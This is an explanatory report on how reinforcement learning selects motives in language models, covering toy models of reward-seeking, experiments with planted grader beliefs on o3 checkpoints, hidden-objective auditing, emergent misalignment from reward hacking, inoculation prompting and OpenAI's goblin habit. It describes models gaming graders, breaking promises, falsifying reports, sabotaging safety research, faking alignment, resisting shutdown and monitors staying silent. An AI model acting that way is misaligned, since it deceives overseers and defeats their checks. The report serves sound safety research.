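The chain describes a single episode, so it leaves out the order of events in training. If a model tries a cheat early in training and gets caught, it may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Brown and Young's agents showed a mild form of this dependence on history. If the effect is strong in language models, knowing how much reward each motive would earn won't be enough to predict which one training selects.

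### Why a useless trait can spread

Training can make a stock phrase more common because the phrase tends to come before checked arithmetic, and it can make thoughts about the grader more common in the same way. In an invented example, a model makes eight attempts at one coding problem. An attempt succeeds if the model re-runs the tests before answering and fails otherwise. In some attempts, the model also mentions the grader in its reasoning.

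| Attempt | Mentions the grader | Re-runs the tests | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | No | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 6 | No | No | 0 | −0.5 |
| 7 | No | No | 0 | −0.5 |
| 8 | No | No | 0 | −0.5 |

Mentioning the grader makes no difference once we know whether the model re-ran the tests. But attempts that mention it average 0.75 and the others average 0.25, so training that credits every step equally will strengthen it. If $p$ is the share of attempts with the trait, $a$ their average score and $b$ the average score of the rest, the push on the trait is

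$$p(1-p)(a-b)$$

Here the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. This is the same covariance as for the stock phrase, written to show how it depends on the trait's current frequency.

Once the model re-runs the tests in every attempt, all attempts score 1 and the training update falls to zero. Training then stops making the model more likely to mention the grader, but doesn't make it less likely to either. The finished model may keep mentioning the grader, and someone reading its reasoning could easily conclude that this was why it succeeded.

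### Starting tendencies

The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a rare trait gets only a weak push, however well it scores. The research group Geodesic studied the consequences in a toy model with three possible behaviours. Each has an adjustable number $\theta_i$ that determines its probability $\pi_i$, and training changes it in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the behaviour's reward and $\bar r$ is the current average. A behaviour therefore gains more if it scores well, and also if the model already does it often.

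Suppose a model can complete a task in two ways, each earning a reward of 1, while failure earns 0. It starts by using the first way in 30% of attempts and the second in 20%. The first way gets the larger update, which makes it even more common. By the time failures have fallen from 50% to 1%, the first way accounts for 82% of attempts and the second for 17%, even though both earn the same reward. Geodesic gives the example of a model that might complete coding tasks in a happy state or a distressed one, with no effect on its score.

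Training can at first reinforce a common behaviour more than a rarer one that earns more reward. In another version, honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and earn 0.8 on average, while a hack always earns 1. Suppose the model starts with 8% honest attempts, 2% hacks and 90% failures. The update for honesty is then about three times as large as the update for hacking, so the model first learns to do the task properly. But after the failures have disappeared, the hack still earns more than the average, and it slowly takes over. Having fewer hacks at that stage delays the takeover in this version but doesn't prevent it. Hacks that make up 1% of attempts take about eight times as long to reach half as hacks that make up 10%.

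These figures assume perfectly averaged updates. Geodesic also simulated training on small samples, where chance matters more. From the same starting point, some runs happened to try one behaviour early and then settled on it. Starting points that looked safe with averaged updates sometimes led to hacking.

Geodesic then applied the same equations to an aligned motive and a misaligned one that produced the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever motive was more common at the start came to dominate. Training success rose in the same way in both cases, so a developer could not have told from the training score whether a run had produced a trustworthy model.

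Training can reinforce a motive only if the motive occurs while the model is exploring. Many current models probably finish training without certain high-scoring hacks because they never tried them. What a model learned from human text before reinforcement learning therefore strongly affects which motives training selects, especially if training is short.

Some developers also penalise a model for drifting away from its starting behaviour, and then the best policy combines the starting probability $\pi_0$ and the reward in an exact way:

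$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $y$ is an answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out hacking 1% of the time, and a hack earns 0.2 more reward than an honest attempt. The best policy then hacks 7% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.6% of the time with $\beta = 0.02$. The starting tendencies mostly persist when selection is weak (high $\beta$), but strong selection overrides them.

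People disagree about which motives start with an advantage. Many different long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, which favours scheming if each goal is about equally likely. Pursuing reward directly takes less reasoning than working out that reward serves some distant aim, which favours reward-seeking. Narrow habits take even less reasoning. Developers can favour the intended motive by describing it clearly in the training texts. Nobody has measured these advantages well enough to compare them.

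### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, asks when reasoning about reward should win against skills that work without it. It divides a model's attempts at each task environment into two kinds. In one, the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In the other, it relies on *local skill*, meaning habits that suit the environment. The expected reward in an environment is

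$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

where $p$ is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, $a$ is the average reward when the model reasons this way, and $b$ is the average reward when it doesn't. The difference $a - b$ is the *skill gap*. If training follows the gradient of $R$, the push on reward-seeking is again $p(1-p)(a-b)$.

Each skill improves only when the model uses it. Since reward-seeking starts out rare, local skill improves much faster and can close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common. Suppose $p$ is 0.01, $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.3. Under plain gradient ascent, the gradient is about 0.003 for reward-seeking and about 0.208 for local skill, some 70 times larger. In a single environment, training can still select reward-seeking if the initial gap is large and local skill improves slowly. It can also do so without an initial gap if the model gets better at reward-seeking quickly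 enough.

Training on many environments changes the race because learning in one can *transfer* to others. A model that learns to think about the grader in one coding task may do so in others, whereas knowing the quirks of one codebase helps little elsewhere. In the extreme case, reward-seeking transfers completely and local skill doesn't transfer at all. With the same starting numbers everywhere, the pushes in each environment are then as follows.

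| Number of environments | Push on reward-seeking | Push on local skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.208 |
| 100 | 0.297 | 0.208 |

With 100 environments, reward-seeking initially grows faster than local skill. The same learning rule can therefore produce either Turner's litter-picking robot or a model with a general interest in reward, depending partly on how varied the training is.

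*Physics of RL* also calculates how many environments reward-seeking needs to win. The number rises as the starting probability of reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is nearly linear on a log-log plot. In the gradient version above, the initial push is proportional to both the starting probability and the number of environments, so a motive that starts ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments. Reward-seeking can therefore win even from a low starting probability if developers keep adding environments.

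The essay tested whether this pattern depends on every environment being alike. Its simulations used up to 10,000 environments and varied the starting probabilities, skills and learning speeds. Learning transferred more between similar environments. The pattern held as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill.

### What the toy model leaves out

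The argument depends mostly on those two conditions, and no measurements of language models support either one. Variety needn't favour reasoning about the grader if such reasoning doesn't help on most tasks, or if ordinary skills transfer just as well and improve faster. *Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as unrealistic in several respects. It assumes that every attempt is one of two kinds, that transfer from different environments simply adds, that training uses all environments at once, and that both kinds of reasoning can eventually reach a perfect score.

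It also assumes that improving one skill does not improve the other. In practice, a reward-seeking model that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to write the code, so it would benefit from any general improvement in coding. The essay notes that including this benefit would make reward-seeking easier to learn.

A commenter objected that the essay's model ignores the computation needed to think about the grader. If that thinking always relies on local skill to do the actual work, improving the skill directly may be a more effective result of training. The commenter also pointed out that generality doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from useful abilities such as arithmetic, which also transfers widely.

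The equations would be the same if the general motive were "find out what the user wants and do it", which weakens the pessimistic reading. Varied training would favour this motive too, as long as it improved scores in most environments. Reward-seeking has an extra advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, so the effect of variety on a model's motives depends on how accurately the rewards reflect the user's wishes.

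In another exchange, about what reward-seeking means, a commenter distinguished whether a model plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. A model could plan carefully to satisfy a fixed scoring rule and never consider tampering with it. The essay's definition is broader and covers any habitual reasoning about the grading process that the model acts on. Under that definition, a reward-seeker might behave well in new situations, for instance by asking what a good grader would reward.

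The essay proposes testing the model on small language models before applying it to commercial ones. Researchers would fine-tune a small language model so that reward-seeking reasoning gives it an advantage on chosen tasks, measure how much each skill transfers, and then check whether adding environments has the predicted effect.

### The wider family of fitness-seekers

Pursuing reward is only one way a model could get selected by training. Redwood Research argues that the case for reward-seeking applies equally to closely related aims, since all of them are simple and work in every training environment. Unlike scheming, these aims don't require the model to keep working out whether earning reward still serves some further goal. If that reasoning never affects behaviour during training, it may disappear, leaving a model that pursues reward for its own sake. This is one way a means could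 become an end in a system that represents its goals.

A reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the return that training will use to reinforce its present action. The two behave identically when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, but they can behave differently when different steps earn different rewards. Redwood Research considers the narrower motive potentially safer, because a model can do little to take power in a single action and might find it harder to collude with itself across actions.

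A *deployment-influence seeker* wants to shape what the released model does, and will give up reward now to do so. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker with what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*, in which they truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside a sealed environment. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if this persuades the developers to retrain it, while an influence-seeker should decline because it wants to be released. The test works only if the model believes the offer, which it may not if it knows how often developers run fictional tests.

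Training against such results could leave developers with fewer warning signs without making the model safer. A model penalised for taking the reward may learn to distrust the offer, or training may select a motive that is harder to detect. Redwood Research expects pure reward-seekers to be noticeable at some stage before they become dangerous, but is less confident about influence-seekers.

A model's motives would also affect how it acts as a monitor. Suppose developers use one copy of a model to watch another for misbehaviour. A reward-seeking monitor would probably report the other copy, since accurate reports earn reward and it gains nothing from the other's success. An influence-seeking monitor might stay silent if it expected a report to stop the model's release. Neither prediction is reliable when the misbehaviour is too subtle for the developers to check.

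These types are idealised, and Redwood Research expects real models to have blurred mixtures of them. Redwood is also far from certain that any fitness-seeker will emerge. The types are most useful for showing that evidence against one motive may not count against a similar one. For example, a model that declines free reward in an honest test could be loyal to its users or protecting its chance of release.

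### Changing and measuring the pressures

If several motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour, developers might try to control which one training reinforces. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, distinguishes changes to a model's starting motives from changes to the behaviour each motive produces and to the way training reinforces it. *Inoculation prompting* aims to keep hacking from strengthening a desire for reward by telling the model during training that a certain hack is acceptable, so that hacking counts as following instructions. Puria warns that the technique might instead strengthen the desire for reward and tie it to particular features of the training environment.

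Removing a model's knowledge of graders carries a similar risk. A model may currently follow automated graders to the letter but pay more attention to intent when it works with people. If it became worse at recognising automated graders, training would still reward literal compliance, but the model might learn to comply literally on tasks in general, including its work with people. Puria presents this as a possible outcome, not the most likely one, and would probably still support removing knowledge of *specific* training environments and tests.

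To choose between such remedies, developers need to know why a trait is spreading. If mentioning the grader raises the score, they need to fix the grader. If mentioning the grader merely accompanies careful testing, as in the table of eight attempts, fixing the grader won't help, and they need a way to credit the testing without crediting the mention.

Arguments about why traits spread during reinforcement learning have so far been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, presents *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it empirically on several models and training pipelines. Apollo Research wants measurements that can test the qualitative arguments, so that developers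 can act on the pressures that make misaligned traits more common.

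## Experiments on proxy motives in language models

In 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed its grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changed. They used four *checkpoints* (copies saved at different points in training) of OpenAI's o3 model.

One could try to change a model's belief by stating the new one in the prompt, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model followed the users' preference instead of the grader's. Its answer alone would have suggested loyalty to users, but it sided with them because it thought graders would reward that.

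### Planting opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead put the belief into the model by further training. For each belief, a language model wrote roughly 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in an imaginary world where the belief was true. The researchers then trained a copy of the o3 checkpoint to predict the text of these documents, as in ordinary pretraining. The documents described only what a grader or other party preferred and never showed an AI model acting on that preference, because the copy might then have simply imitated that behavior.

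An early version of the experiment taught models one belief at a time, which made the results impossible to interpret. Suppose a model learns from the documents that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language) to longer for-loops. If it starts writing list comprehensions, it may want to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured list comprehensions. It wrote them because it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law.

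The final version sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that another party $D$ prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers with the feature, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If list comprehensions appear in 70% of answers when the grader prefers them and in 40% when the grader prefers loops, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the other party had more influence. A gap of zero may mean that both parties influence the model equally or that neither influences it.

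Percentage points also understate changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate can't move much further. The researchers therefore compare different features and tests using the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, going from 95% to 99% is a much bigger change than going from 50% to 54%, because the first multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by only 1.2.

### The grader against users and developers

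The first experiments used three choices of programming style with no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. The four parties were the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little to a programmer, European law. Each combination of style, pair of parties and direction needed its own copy of the model, for a total of 36 copies per checkpoint.

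In results averaged over 14 programming tests, the checkpoints often sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, and they did so more strongly later in training. The gap between the two parties in pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little.

That contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that training specifically increased the grader's influence. The same contrast could appear if later checkpoints were merely better at absorbing the documents, because their gap would grow wherever they already favoured one party and stay near zero where they favoured neither. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

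The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on tasks that combined programming with a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why, but the model may have recalled the documents less often in those last two settings.

### Promises kept for the grader

Using the grader's favourite quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers ran a second experiment about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then received a programming task that it could complete only with that tool.

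| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

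The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they corrupted an honest model. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In both cases the model mostly did what it thought the grader would reward, which in one case was being honest. A developer who saw only the 9% would have had no reason to suspect this.

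The documents may also have made promise-keeping more prominent in general. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents had reduced the rate of broken promises to well below its starting level, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either copy's rate alone.

In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The belief about the grader again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

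These checkpoints came from a training run that focused on capabilities. They had received no safety training and OpenAI never released them, so the 87% isn't an estimate of how often the public version of o3 breaks promises. The experiment shows what reinforcement learning for capabilities did to one model, but it didn't test how much of the effect safety training would remove, or whether such training would change the model's motive or only teach it that graders also reward honesty.

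### Models with known motives

Nobody knows the true motives of an o3 checkpoint, so the researchers also tried the method on models whose motives they had chosen. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to serve one party, kept the attempts in which it did so, removed the instruction from its reasoning and trained it on the result.

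On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three versions. The gap between grader and users for the grader-pleasing version was 81 points in the grader's favour. On the three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the new motive was weaker than the other two. The measure had still moved towards users compared with the original model, so it may be better at detecting a change in a model than at identifying whom the model serves.

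A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour on short Python problems for one style choice, whether to use list comprehensions or loops.

| Model | Before training on hackable tasks | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
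| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the models started following the grader's preferences about loops. They seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fits Redwood Research's impression that this model had learned less from the training. The comparison is also less natural for Kimi, which has little reason to follow the preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

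### What a gap leaves open

The gap measures how much the model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, but not whether the model wants approval as an end or as a means. It also covers only the parties that the researchers thought to include. A model might side with the grader against users but give more weight than to either to written principles that no document mentioned.

Training on thousands of false documents may change more than the intended belief, and the researchers didn't broadly compare the altered copies with the originals on unrelated tasks. They also had to revise the documents and the training procedure many times to get reliable results, so a null result in a new model may be due to a flawed procedure. More capable models may detect that a belief was planted and stop acting on it.

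The first known attempt to repeat the experiment on another model's training run found no effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model follow its grader. It can't show whether Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to have this effect, or whether the procedure needed more adjustment for Olmo. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training therefore still comes from one training run of one model family.

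Other evidence comes from models' written reasoning and internal activity. In tests that targeted reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please a grader in 39–42%, so reading the reasoning alone would miss some cases. Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in its Claude Fable 5 model. Suppressing it during test runs lowered the model's reward and changed its behaviour, though mostly in habits of style and presentation.

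### A model that learned what graders like

The contrastive experiments measure a motive that training has already produced. An earlier experiment, run at Anthropic in 2025, deliberately created one, also with synthetic documents. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases and trained a model on documents that attributed them to reward models. One of the invented biases was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong.

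They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases when answering and held back the other five. The model also exploited those five. Because the biases were arbitrary, it couldn't have inferred those five from training on the other 47. It must have combined a general rule, to do whatever reward models rate highly, with what it had read about their biases.

This is better evidence of a represented goal than a maze agent collecting surplus keys. Those keys looked like the ones that had led to reward in training. The five biases, however, had nothing in common with the other 47 except the claim that reward models rated them highly, so 47 separate habits wouldn't have produced the five.

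The model also learned to hide what it was doing. Anthropic then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a similar model so that others can test detection methods (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Anthropic's experiment shows that a language model can turn knowledge about graders into a general aim. But the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the training to act on it, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens by accident.

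### From harmless shortcuts to other misbehaviour

Learning a shortcut may also change a model's behaviour in situations that don't involve graders. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had found that training a model on insecure code could make it give harmful advice and behave deceptively in unrelated conversations. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Insecure code can harm people, so it was still unclear whether training on a harmless form of cheating would have the same effect.

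Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *School of Reward Hacks*. They collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the scoring rule in a small task, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Typically, the user states the rule, and the assistant satisfies it while ignoring its obvious purpose. The researchers then trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to imitate these examples.

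The trained models gamed scoring rules in new settings. They chose less knowledgeable graders and, when they could write their own reward function, wrote one that gave them a high score. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies of ruling as a dictator, gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind.

The results fit the idea that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit evaluations, and that this disposition is linked to other kinds of bad conduct. However, the models learned by imitating examples and were never rewarded for taking the shortcuts. The study therefore shows what a model infers from examples of cheating, not what it learns when it discovers a cheat and is rewarded for it.

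### When training rewards the cheating

Anthropic studied that second case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first used synthetic documents or a prompt to tell a pretrained model about several ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick makes the program exit with a success signal before the tests can fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks where these tricks would work.

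At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour, even though the rewards had favoured only the cheating. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. When asked to help write code for research on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with people who had malicious aims.

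The proposed explanation is that models learn during pretraining to associate cheating on tests with other kinds of dishonesty, because the two often occur in the same people in human writing. Rewarding an answer that the model regards as cheating would then strengthen the whole character that would give such an answer. Research on the insecure-code effect gives this some support. Wang and colleagues (2025) found internal features that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening these features made models misbehave across many kinds of tasks.

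On this account, training a model on one dishonest act makes other dishonest acts more likely, much as training Brown and Young's agents on one red object made other red objects more attractive to them. But here the shared feature is the model's interpretation of the act, which the prompt can change.

Attempts to reproduce this finding with open models have been less consistent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats both the document and prompt versions of the experiment, using open models because outsiders have no access to Claude or Anthropic's training tasks. It found some of the same misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models can learn to cheat without developing the more extreme misalignment.

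Models differ in how readily they generalize from one cheat to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to train models to hack with reinforcement learning. When they instead trained models on examples of hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized the behavior to new problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

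### Giving permission for the shortcut

If the harm comes from how the model interprets its cheating, changing that interpretation should reduce the harm even if the model keeps cheating. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, in which the prompt permits or requests the unwanted behaviour during training but not when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals. They attribute this to the instruction, which already makes Spanish the expected response and so leaves little for training to change in the model's general behaviour. The instruction doesn't account for the capitals, so the model learns to use them whether or not the instruction is present.

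This resembles blocking, because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish and the model's default language gets little of the credit.

Wichers and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to bad behaviour and found that models told to misbehave during training were less likely to misbehave later without the instruction. The instruction worked better if it strongly produced the bad behaviour before training, presumably because an instruction the model ignores doesn't explain why it misbehaves.

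The most demanding test of the idea was in Anthropic's study, where a single line in the prompt presenting hacking as acceptable reduced final misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. This is also good evidence for the proposed mechanism. With or without that line, the model performed the same tricks for the same rewards, so the tricks alone can't explain why it became broadly misaligned in one case and mostly didn't in the other.

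Inoculation doesn't make the training tasks harder to cheat on, and a model that cheats on nearly every task learns less about solving them honestly. Developers also have to know which behaviour to mention. Fixing the tasks so that cheating fails is a more direct remedy. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists this, inoculation and more varied safety training as three measures that worked in Anthropic's study. Variety mattered because safety training based on ordinary conversations had left the model well behaved in conversations but still misaligned when it worked as an agent.

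The improvement may also be less complete than it appears in tests. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation a partial remedy and cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until a trigger appears in the context. A model might then pass the usual tests but misbehave when a prompt contains such a trigger, which is close to the danger Puria described.

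### Rewarding good traits

If rewarding one kind of bad behaviour can make a model worse in general, rewarding good behaviour might make it better in general. OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to reward 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one conversation, a user writing about a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. The reward goes to answers that clearly retract the claim and don't invent a replacement.

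The comparison model used the same amount of computing power and only the usual data. The trained model did better on 44 of the 53 tests developed separately from the new conversations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Its gain was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on three.

Two further experiments tested whether the effects of training carried over to other subjects. A model trained on good behaviour only in conversations about health improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. On programming tasks that can't be completed honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40, still far from perfect. Another model improved on tests about health after training that left out both health and science.

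The improvement came from the reward rather than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests.

Some of the gain could have come from refusing more requests. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%, and the trained model's refusal rate in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

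The trained model was also harder to steer toward bad behavior. A prompt to play a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests by 0.25 and the trained model's by 0.12. Both models responded about equally to a prompt for careful medical advice, so the trained model hadn't just become less responsive to instructions. Further training on bad medical advice also worsened the trained model less, but the comparison model in that experiment had received no reinforcement learning at all, so reinforcement learning of any kind might explain the difference.

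These scores can't show whether the model values honesty or has become better at recognising what graders want. Jagadeesh and colleagues consider the related possibility that it behaves well only when it notices a test. The trained model did better on 14 of the 16 tests that used data from real conversations, so the improvement isn't confined to artificial questions. But the average gain on those tests was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the whole set. Planting opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards would be a more direct test, because a model that values honesty should stay honest even after learning that its grader rewards something else.

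Outside researchers have reproduced the main results on one open model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, for 100 steps with their own data. The model improved on the rewarded traits in subjects it hadn't trained on, did better on separate alignment tests and became more resistant to prompts that asked it to play a harmful character. Two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small, showed much weaker effects. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. GPT-OSS models may also generalise more from narrow training, whether it teaches good or bad behaviour, since they extended a habit of hacking to new problems more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

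## Proxy habits observed in released AI models

When a released model shows an odd habit, its developers have to work backwards to the training that produced it, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the reward and then watch what the model learns. Developers also rarely have a differently trained copy of the model to compare it with. The best-documented investigation of this kind is OpenAI's search for why its models kept mentioning goblins.

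### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI first measured the habit after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed, since both words were still rare.

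Creature words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found out where most of them came from. ChatGPT users could pick a personality, which added a set of instructions, called a *system prompt*, ahead of the conversation. The prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high as in all other responses:

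$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

That ratio alone doesn't show that training was the cause. The prompt encourages whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than others do.

OpenAI found better evidence in the training records. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, while a reward unaffected by those words would have done so in about half. Because the comparison held the task fixed, differences in what users ask about can't explain the result.

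The audit doesn't show whether answers got higher reward because of the word itself or because of a general playfulness that tends to come with it. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answers again would settle this. Training would make the word more common in either case, just as it makes a stock phrase more common when the phrase tends to appear with checked arithmetic, but the two cases need different fixes.

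OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects some guesses, including one that a couple of human raters were very fond of goblin imagery. This guess is compatible with OpenAI's account, because a reward can reflect its raters' tastes.

### How the habit left the personality

The faulty reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it doesn't directly explain goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked how often the model used creature words during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions without it rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if mentions in a given number of responses doubled from 78 to 156 with the prompt, they would roughly double from 1 to 2 without it. This pattern could come from a single change in the network that made creature words more likely everywhere, or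 from a second reward that favoured them in ordinary conversations. OpenAI concluded from its evidence as a whole that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

The habit could also spread through the training data. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example answers, which developers often take from earlier models. Once the reward had made goblins more common, some answers that mentioned them became examples, and the next model learned to mention goblins more often. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

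The model generalised wrongly when its habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. A model that learned the habit from ordinary answers containing goblins has a different problem, because it generalised correctly from bad examples.

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, whose prompt brought out the habit most strongly, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring the personality couldn't change the data that had already gone into GPT-5.5. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

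For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it. For users who want the goblin references, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

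### Goblins under controlled conditions

OpenAI's case prompted a controlled experiment on when a habit stays confined to the prompt under which a model learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always included the word "goblin". Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, and the researchers then counted uses of the word under all 15. They repeated this with three other behaviours (short reasoning, flattery and reward hacking), training 120 models in all.

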